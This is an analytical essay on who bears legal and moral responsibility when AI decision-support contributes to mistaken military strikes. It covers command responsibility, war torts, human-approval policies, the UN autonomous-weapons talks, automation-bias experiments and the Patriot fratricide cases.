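The *Delalić* judgment set out three requirements for command responsibility. The accused must have been the superior of the person who committed the crime, must have known or had reason to know about it, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. To count as a superior, the accused must have had effective control over that person, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime.

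Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he or she knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes, while a civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them. Just Security's analysis of Minab applies the civilian standard to commanders, which makes the law seem more lenient towards them than it is. A defence secretary is a civilian, but a court might apply the stricter military standard to one who effectively acts as a commander.

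Even on the stricter rule, someone under the commander must have committed a crime. If the database clerk was careless, the analyst was fooled and the crew trusted the file, there may have been no criminal for the commander to stop. The machine cannot count as the criminal, because it has no intention or knowledge in the legal sense and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. A decision-support system also does not carry out the attack itself.

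The doctrine does apply when people use software as cover for their own wrongdoing. Suppose a colonel learns that analysts regularly recognise schools in the images but approve them as barracks to meet a quota. The analysts are committing or helping to commit war crimes, and a colonel who does nothing is liable as their superior.

Some writers on autonomous weapons would close the gap by treating the system as a subordinate. The comparison has some appeal because a commander can monitor software, restrict it or switch it off, which resembles supervising troops. Under this approach, a commander who received repeated reports that a program confused ambulances with troop carriers would have to act on them, just as with reports about a violent platoon.

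But the comparison fails at several points. A commander in the field can usually stop using a model but cannot correct it, since the company or a distant programme office controls its training. Punishing a model makes no sense, and retraining it is just a repair. More seriously, courts would have to treat a software error as a crime even though nobody had the required state of mind. A commander who carelessly let a program pick a school as a target could be guilty because he or she "should have known", although one who carelessly picked it from a map would be innocent under the Rome Statute. It is hard to see why using software should make the same carelessness criminal. Judges also could not adopt the proposal on their own, because Article 22 of the Statute forbids them to extend a crime by analogy.

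### Liability for reckless deployment

It would be simpler to judge commanders for their own decision to use the system. Suppose a general reads a test report showing that a program wrongly labels a third of schools in towns as barracks. The general puts it into service in a city anyway, with orders to approve its recommendations within seconds, and children die in the first week. The prosecution would not have to find a subordinate who committed a crime or treat the program as a criminal subordinate.

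Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, a court could treat the general as having wilfully attacked civilians if the evidence connected the orders to particular strikes. With an error rate that high, a prosecutor might even satisfy Article 30 of the Rome Statute, since the general must have known that the program would send missiles into schools. Most real cases would involve lower error rates and vaguer warnings, and the Statute would rarely support a conviction in those cases.

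Governments could create a new offence of recklessly deploying a targeting system that causes civilian deaths. The law would have to specify what the accused must have known about the system's defects and which safeguards they must have omitted. Otherwise it could be criticised as vague, the same complaint that kept precautions out of the Rome Statute. Fear of prosecution might also lead commanders to avoid software even when it is more accurate than the tired analysts it would replace. Requiring proof that the accused actually knew of a serious defect would address much of that concern. The offence could also cover ministers and procurement officials.

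### Dereliction of duty

Military law can punish carelessness that the law of war crimes does not cover. Article 92 of the Uniform Code makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It does not have to prove intent to hit civilians. Just Security describes this as the most realistic charge over Minab, if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a particular person.

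The analyst who overlooked the date on the picture could be guilty of dereliction if orders required checking it. The commander could be too, for approving targets without the review that regulations required. But the official who lawfully abolished the review would have made both harder to convict, because the duty to conduct it would no longer exist. The American rules also excuse ineptitude. An analyst who tried hard to understand a confusing screen and failed is not derelict, although whoever assigned an untrained analyst might be.

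The penalties are modest. When a negligent dereliction causes death, the maximum is 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The Code generally covers only people in uniform. Many intelligence analysts are civilians, but their employers can reprimand or dismiss them. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, partly because of an outdated map, the CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six.

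A general from outside the chain of command involved is leading the inquiry into the Minab case. The army calls this a 15-6 inquiry, which establishes the facts and recommends further action. Kumar found that American inquiries into comparable strikes between 1999 and 2019 focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes, and that the Defense Department disciplined personnel in only a few cases.

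### Kunduz and Kabul

The Kunduz hospital strike shows that discipline can follow a violation that nobody prosecutes. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship was looking for a building the Taliban had seized. The crew had left in a hurry without a proper briefing, and the coordinates they entered pointed to an open field. So they searched for a building that matched the description they had received, and fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity had already given American forces the hospital's location.

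Forty-two people died. Hathaway and Khan record that the military disciplined 16 service members, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, but no one was court-martialled. Investigators accepted that some personnel had violated both the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. They found no war crime because they considered that label "typically reserved for intentional acts", as Kumar quotes. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, they would also have had to ask whether anyone knowingly took an unjustified risk.

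The US military punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021. Drone operators had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bombing during the American evacuation. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and what the operators took for explosives were probably containers of water. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

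Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Video showed a child near the target two minutes before the launch, but he thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendations, which did not include disciplining anyone.

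The threat to the evacuation was real, since a suicide bomber had killed about 180 people at Kabul airport three days earlier. That makes a quick decision easier to excuse than at Minab, where the target was a fixed building that satellite images had shown for years to be a school. But Said also recommended that future strike teams include someone assigned to challenge the prevailing view of a target. If an armed force adopts that rule, an officer who leaves the post empty can no longer argue that nobody had a duty to object.

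## The argument that no one can fairly be blamed

When a learning machine contributes to a death, there may be no guilty person to find. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) makes this argument about learning machines in general, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) makes a similar one about autonomous weapons. By contrast, when nobody is punished for a mistaken strike, as after the one in Kabul, critics usually assume that a guilty person has escaped punishment.

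### The argument in five steps

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. The makers of a learning system do not have enough control over what it does in use, and cannot foresee it.
3. Neither do its users.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias begins with a candle. A person who uses it normally and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. By supplying instructions, the maker of a product in effect transfers control of it to the user. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half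 an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the company. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one in a manual.

Sparrow's example is an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. If its programmers warned that it might attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle accepted that risk. Once the machine can learn and choose, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander is easier to blame when the weapon resembles artillery, since anyone who fires a gun accepts that some shells will land off target. But blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the machine really chooses its own targets. To be punished, the machine would have to be able to suffer in a way that a victim's grieving relatives could take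 seriously. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes.

### What survives when a person approves

Sparrow and Matthias wrote mainly about machines that act alone. Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but expected armies to abandon it as combat became faster. Matthias dismissed human checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, remarking that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available to check it. But armed forces do have experts, and they use decision-support systems because those experts cannot look at everything.

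In the warehouse case, the commander can refuse to strike, which restores much of the control that is missing according to the argument, but the problem of foresight remains. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons for friend and foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but has no time to examine the data behind a wrong icon. Control can also become nominal. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to dissent.

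For decision-support systems, the argument is mostly about excusable ignorance. The commander could have rejected the system's advice but had no good reason to. Officers misled by usually reliable informants were in a similar position long before AI.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is plausible, but its force depends on what a person must be able to foresee. Matthias says that knowing how often a machine works well is no use, because a statistic does not guarantee that it will work this time, but this standard is too demanding. Someone who knows that a car's brakes fail once in every hundred stops cannot predict which stop will go wrong, but is plainly to blame for driving it through a town. Criminal law treats recklessness in much the same way.

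A buyer can often find out such rates in advance. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have replaced both, and versions adapted for military use may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a buyer's choice of model can affect the level of risk, even if nobody can predict a particular strike.

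Premises 2 and 3 are also hard to reconcile. Sparrow excuses programmers who warned about a weakness, but the warning gives users the knowledge that, under premise 3, they lack. If the programmers knew about the weakness and kept quiet, they are to blame. Both premises can therefore be true only of a weakness that neither the programmers nor the users knew about or could reasonably have discovered. Such weaknesses exist, because models are opaque even when they have stopped learning, but these account for a small part of what goes wrong with software.

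*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes premise 4 and points out that people in this debate mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow asks whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others ask who must explain and justify what happened. Today's decision-support systems are poor candidates for responsibility in either sense. A model can produce reasons for its recommendation, but it has no duties to the victims and loses nothing if the reasons are bad.

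Using a system may be acceptable even if nobody is to blame for its errors. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept military robots on similar terms, provided the robots reduce the overall risk, minimise the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people dispute what it means for AI. They also object to leaving the acceptable failure rate to technical experts, who may honestly but wrongly believe that they did enough. These are good reasons for setting the standard publicly, but they don't show that every blameless death makes a weapon unethical. Sparrow himself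 allows for accidents in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

### Four gaps, and decisions that are not fully one's own

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four problems. Matthias and Sparrow describe a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone has a valid excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to others. The commander might be unable to tell the flour merchant's family why the warehouse looked military. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to a parliament or a court, for instance because a company keeps the workings of its model secret. An active responsibility gap exists when people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the training or motivation to fulfil it.

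One gap can exist without the others. Suppose that six months after the strike, engineers work out exactly why the model misread the warehouse. The minister can now explain the error to parliament, but the commander may still have been unable to foresee it. A commander who ignored an obvious warning is culpable even if nobody ever explains the recommendation.

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that decision-support systems in particular raise another problem. A decision is a person's own to the extent that it reflects their values. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who tries to balance specialist skills, team spirit and diversity. She uses software that ranks applicants without showing how it weighs these qualities. If she follows the ranking, her choice partly reflects values she never endorsed, even if the software got every fact right.

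Software that ranks targets has to weigh military value against expected civilian deaths. Even software that only labels buildings involves a value judgement, because someone had to decide how certain it must be before it calls a building a barracks, and a cautious commander might have set a higher threshold. Zeiser treats ownership as a matter of degree and suggests that users should be able to see the system's values and, where possible, adjust them.

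Commanders have always applied values that other people chose, such as the limits on civilian harm in their orders. But a known authority issues those orders, and the commander can read them. A weighting inside a model may come from an engineer who never saw it as a decision about how many civilians could die. This is a good reason to show commanders the weighting, but not to excuse them. As Zeiser accepts, a person who relies on an opaque system may deserve blame for negligence even if they cannot explain the decision.

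### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Many writers respond to the responsibility gap in the same way, by looking for an earlier moment when someone did have control. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks for that person in the military chain of command. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that then kills civilians unlawfully.

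This reply works in most realistic cases, but only if the earlier choice was wrong. If a commander must choose between a program that nobody fully understands and exhausted analysts who make more mistakes, choosing the program is right, and the commander is not to blame when one of its rarer errors kills someone. A commander who could easily have asked for the test results or barred the program's use in towns, but did not, has a much weaker defense.

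Zeiser, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) set a stricter condition, arguing that a person is accountable for an AI-assisted decision only if that person had access to the reasons behind the system's output. If this were a condition for all blame, it would reward commanders who deliberately chose systems that give no reasons. It makes more sense as a standard for buying software.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. If a defence minister did this, parliament would know whom to question and perhaps remove. But a court could not fairly imprison the minister for an error he or she could not have prevented, because volunteering to take responsibility does not make an innocent person guilty.

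### Organisations that are responsible when no member is

The five-step argument covers makers, users and machines, but omits the organisation they work for. An army can compare the results of thousands of strikes, keep records for decades and redesign its procedures. It can therefore know and control things that no single member can, so premises 2 and 3 are much less convincing when applied to the army as a whole.

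A 1998 accident that did not involve AI illustrates this. An American military aircraft on a training flight in Italy cut a cable-car line, killing twenty people. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes a letter in which Senator Charles Robb urged the United States to compensate the families. Robb wrote that it might never be clear which individual act had caused the accident, but that "ultimate responsibility lies with the United States".

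The usual objection is that an organisation has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishing individuals deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and helps to avoid collective blame. These are strong reasons to prosecute guilty people, but they can't justify punishing an innocent officer just because the victims need someone to condemn.

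### Five people and a clinic

In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm. People often confuse this with the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, as happened in government departments and companies long before AI. Blog of the APA (2023), for example, describes the responsibility gap as the difficulty of showing that any one party is responsible, or of dividing the blame. But blame can be hard to divide only if somebody deserves some.

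In an invented case, a system recommends a strike on an enemy radio post, which is in fact a clinic that opened two days earlier. Nine patients die. Five people contributed:

- The developer trained the model on the best available images and disclosed every weakness the company had found.
- The ministry's tester tried the model on thousands of buildings in similar towns and found few errors and no pattern in them.
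- The drone operator filmed the building that morning, but a tarpaulin hid the patients' entrance.
- The analyst checked the latest list of protected sites, which did not yet include the clinic, and found an intercepted message that seemed to confirm the recommendation.
- The commander read the file, asked how old the pictures were, and approved the strike.

Engineers later find that the model mistook the clinic's generator and aerial for military equipment. All five people helped to cause the deaths. But Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, in discussing autonomous weapons, that causing an attack does not make someone legally responsible unless they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Nobody here was even negligent, so this is a true culpability gap. The gap is not unique to AI, though, because a human analyst could have misread the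 same aerial.

Now suppose each of them was slightly careless. The developer left a minor weakness out of the manual, and the tester skipped some images to meet a deadline. The drone operator made one pass instead of two, the analyst read only half of the intercepted message, and the commander asked no questions.

Suppose each person had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the mistake if careful and a 30 per cent chance if careless, and that the five chances were independent. The mistake would get through about 3 per cent of the time if everyone were careful (0.5 to the power of five) and about 17 per cent if everyone were careless (0.7 to the power of five). Together, the five people's carelessness made the deaths more than five times as likely. Yet if just one of them had been careful, the risk would still have been about 12 per cent.

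Each of the five deserves some blame for a small lapse, and perhaps a reprimand, but none deserves to be treated as the killer of nine people. The army is responsible for more than any of them, because only the army could see that all five checks had weakened at once. If a senior officer knew this and did nothing, that officer may deserve more blame than any of the five.

On the public evidence, Minab looks much more like a case of carelessness. Explaining why the 2019 note went astray or why old records went unreviewed does not require an opaque model. Calling the case a responsibility gap would excuse people whom investigators might still identify.

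### War torts

The families of the nine patients have lost just as much if nobody was negligent as if someone was. But if the law excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, the state owes them nothing. Reisman, an international lawyer who earlier proposed a general duty to compensate civilians, cites the treaty rules on compensation, which apply only when a state has violated the law of war. Crootof's "war torts" would give such families a claim.

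A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can seek compensation. The machines of the Industrial Revolution injured many people whom their owners never meant to harm, and domestic tort law changed in response. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create a similar need for change in international law. Unlike criminal law, which condemns the guilty, tort law can make someone pay for the harm from a dangerous activity that society still wants to allow.

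Crootof's 2016 proposal would make states strictly liable for their autonomous weapons. Strict liability would give states a reason to consider how often they use a dangerous weapon, as well as how carefully. A state could still defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

Governments might find it easier to pay if payment did not imply guilt. The United States, for example, was willing to pay for the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 but not to accept fault for what others called a massacre.

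The 2016 proposal would not help the clinic's patients, because an officer approved the strike. It could even encourage states to avoid liability by having someone confirm each target in a few seconds. A later article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, which would remove much of that incentive. The families would then not need to prove that the software or anyone who used it was at fault.

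Crootof suggests a treaty could create a special tribunal, where independent representatives would bring claims for victims who lack money or whose governments do not want a dispute. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) contrasts a permanent system with one-off bodies, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, that help only particular groups.

States have shown little interest in anything like this. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but that few have entered into force. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. The states most likely to owe money under a war torts treaty could refuse to join it.

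The proposal might also change how armies fight. Ronen acknowledges in *Avoid or compensate* that a rule close to strict liability would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. If an attacker had to pay for every civilian death, a defender could make attacks more expensive by putting soldiers in blocks of flats. A tribunal could make the defender pay part of the compensation, but it would then have to judge how each side behaved, making claims slower and harder to prove.

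Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry instead that compensation without fault may draw attention away from culpability and from the duty to prevent harm. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, but a government that has paid may still find it easier to close an investigation. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring the state both to pay and to publish an account of what went wrong. Sparrow thought that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died and who was responsible, which they cannot learn from a payment alone.

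## What human approval requires and how well it works

Governments usually respond to worries about military AI by promising that a person will decide. Human approval, often called a human in the loop, means that a person must confirm a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically requires human approval for AI-assisted attacks. The law of war binds the people who plan and decide on attacks, but it does not specify how they must check a machine's advice. The more specific rules are mostly internal policies and political promises, and many cover only autonomous weapons.

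### American policy

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may meet this standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on, even if no one approves each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if the military need is urgent. The directive binds the Pentagon as internal policy, gives victims no right to sue, and does not cover decision-support systems.

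In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In July a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

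The June memorandum applies to all AI that national security agencies use, so it covers decision-support systems. These must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which an agency could do after a strike as well as before it. The sentence stating that commanders remain "responsible and accountable" concerns Americans' civil liberties and privacy, not civilians in a war zone. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability rests with the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Like the directive, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

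### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

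A group of government experts, the CCW GGE, then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. An earlier draft (CCW GGE, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, describes how the chair moved this phrase in early 2026 from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. States must already ensure human control if existing law requires it, but a new duty would bind them only once they accepted it.

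The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report requires "control and human judgment". Earlier wording had the two nouns in the opposite order, and the change leaves "human" attached only to "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the original but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and does not require constant, direct human control.

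The same session settled what the text covers. According to the United Nations, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. It includes a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as tanks, but not one aimed at a particular formation that an officer has picked. Under this definition, a Patriot missile battery that can fire by itself might count even when its crew has switched it to manual. A system that only recommends targets would not count, because it cannot attack anything.

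A deleted provision requiring people to review targets selected by AI before a strike would have come closer to regulating AI advice. The United States and Russia forced its removal, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Tan adds that the two delegations also removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said at the same meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. Human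 Rights Watch nevertheless considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened overnight on 20–21 November. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft something, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The convention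 works by consensus, so the 98 states that campaigners count as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules could not outvote the opponents.

### Political promises, including those on nuclear weapons

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, is not binding, but it covers decision-support systems. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it accept that people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits, make judgments suited to the situation and reduce the risk of automation bias. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a newer UN forum that also deals with military AI in general, which may be a better place than the weapons convention to discuss advisory software.

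The first published version of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted this. Britain, France and the United States had separately promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters for AI advice because it seems to cover the warning and analysis that reach a leader as well as the leader's order. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on a narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which a leader could satisfy even while relying entirely on a false AI warning.

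The Biden administration had also written the broader promise into its 2024 guidance on AI for national security agencies. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the underlying directive "and associated guidance". This removed one written safeguard, but it does not mean the United States has put a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. China said afterward that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Bessent's words would cover decision-support systems, but "take part" could mean anything from studying the evidence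 to pressing a button.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a far more detailed rule, and it is binding law. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

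None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which Article 2 excludes even if a private company supplies them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act describes international law as a more suitable framework for lethal force. If a ministry also uses a military system for civilian work, the Act can apply to that use. A foreign ministry's drafting tool would usually fall outside Article 14 because drafting diplomatic notes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

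Article 14 is still a useful model, because much of it could apply to a targeting program without revealing secrets or slowing an urgent defence. But it mainly regulates design, and a well-designed "reject" button doesn't help if operators have no time to use it.

### Approval, understanding and the power to refuse

Approval is formal if a person with the authority to confirm a recommendation does so. It is informed if that person has also examined the evidence and knows enough about the system's reliability to judge the recommendation. The person has a real power to refuse if they can reject a recommendation, or wait, without having to prove the machine wrong or being punished for the delay.

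A person may have the information to judge a recommendation but little freedom to reject it, or the reverse. In the warehouse case, an analyst may know that the picture is old but work under a quota that makes it hard to refuse. A general may be free to cancel any strike but see only a list of coordinates. Both might sign the same form, and a later reader could not tell from it whether either had a proper chance to prevent the error.

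An operator's power to refuse also depends on the system's defaults and the available alternatives. If a system fires unless someone objects, a distracted operator approves by doing nothing. If the analysts who once found targets by hand have left, a commander who rejects the software's list may have nothing to replace it with. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over weapons. The argument is convincing for the operator but less so for the state, which is responsible for setting up the process.

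### Experiments on trust in machines

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

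People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected whether people changed their answers. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust the software too much, by giving them confidence before they can spot its errors. The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the effect may differ in size among officers.

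*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes an experiment using a simulated drone strike. Participants saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify which an unmarked image had been. An AI agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Participants did not detect that the advice was worthless, though the task was deliberately uncertain, and listening to an adviser can be sensible under those conditions.

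Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored an average of about 85 per cent for their diagnoses, and the second about 73. This was a small medical trial, but like military analysts, the doctors were experts who could have found the answer in the file.

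Aviation research is older, and its setting is closer to a military control room. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false computer message about an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Investigators should therefore be careful about relying on an officer's memory of what was on the screen, even when the officer is honest.

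*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a separate experiment in which students made fewer such errors when researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Fear of answering for a mistake can therefore improve checking. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. An army that says it wants accuracy but measures its analysts by the number of targets they process is unlikely to get careful reviews.

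Adding a human does not always improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. People improved results when they were better than the AI to begin with, and tended to worsen them when the AI was better. People can accept bad advice, but they can also reject good advice, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they overlooked what their instruments showed.

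This evidence weakens the claim that human approval makes an attack safer, but it does not show that armies should stop requiring approval. Most experiments measured average accuracy, but a person may catch the rare, absurd mistake that does the most damage. A person can also ask whether a strike is worth carrying out, which a test of aircraft recognition does not measure.

Ramos (2026) describes the same difficulty from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and a machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and the approval was as informed as anyone could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

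Ramos concludes that AI should inform lethal decisions in close combat but never make them, and acknowledges that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. That conclusion is reasonable, but in the same story human judgment failed when every source agreed, and an AI system that merges all its sources into one recommendation can make them appear to agree when they don't. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

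### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. Both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the crew thought they were under attack.

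A person approved the Patriot missile shot at the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the American army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. The crew had the formal authority to hold fire, but their training and the apparent danger to them discouraged them from doing so.

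Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. No one was killed. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, recounts that the system had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the crew to ready their launchers but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

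The cases call for different remedies. A slower procedure or a second source might have saved the Tornado, because the missile crew had to decide whether to fire. In the F/A-18 case, the important decisions were to leave the system in automatic mode and to make the launchers ready. More training on automation bias would not have helped that crew, because they did not realise they were making the final decision.

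The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootings in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It noted that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions during the campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare classification error was likely to happen eventually. Approval by a tired crew with a minute to decide was weak protection against such an error.

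### The dispute over Lavender

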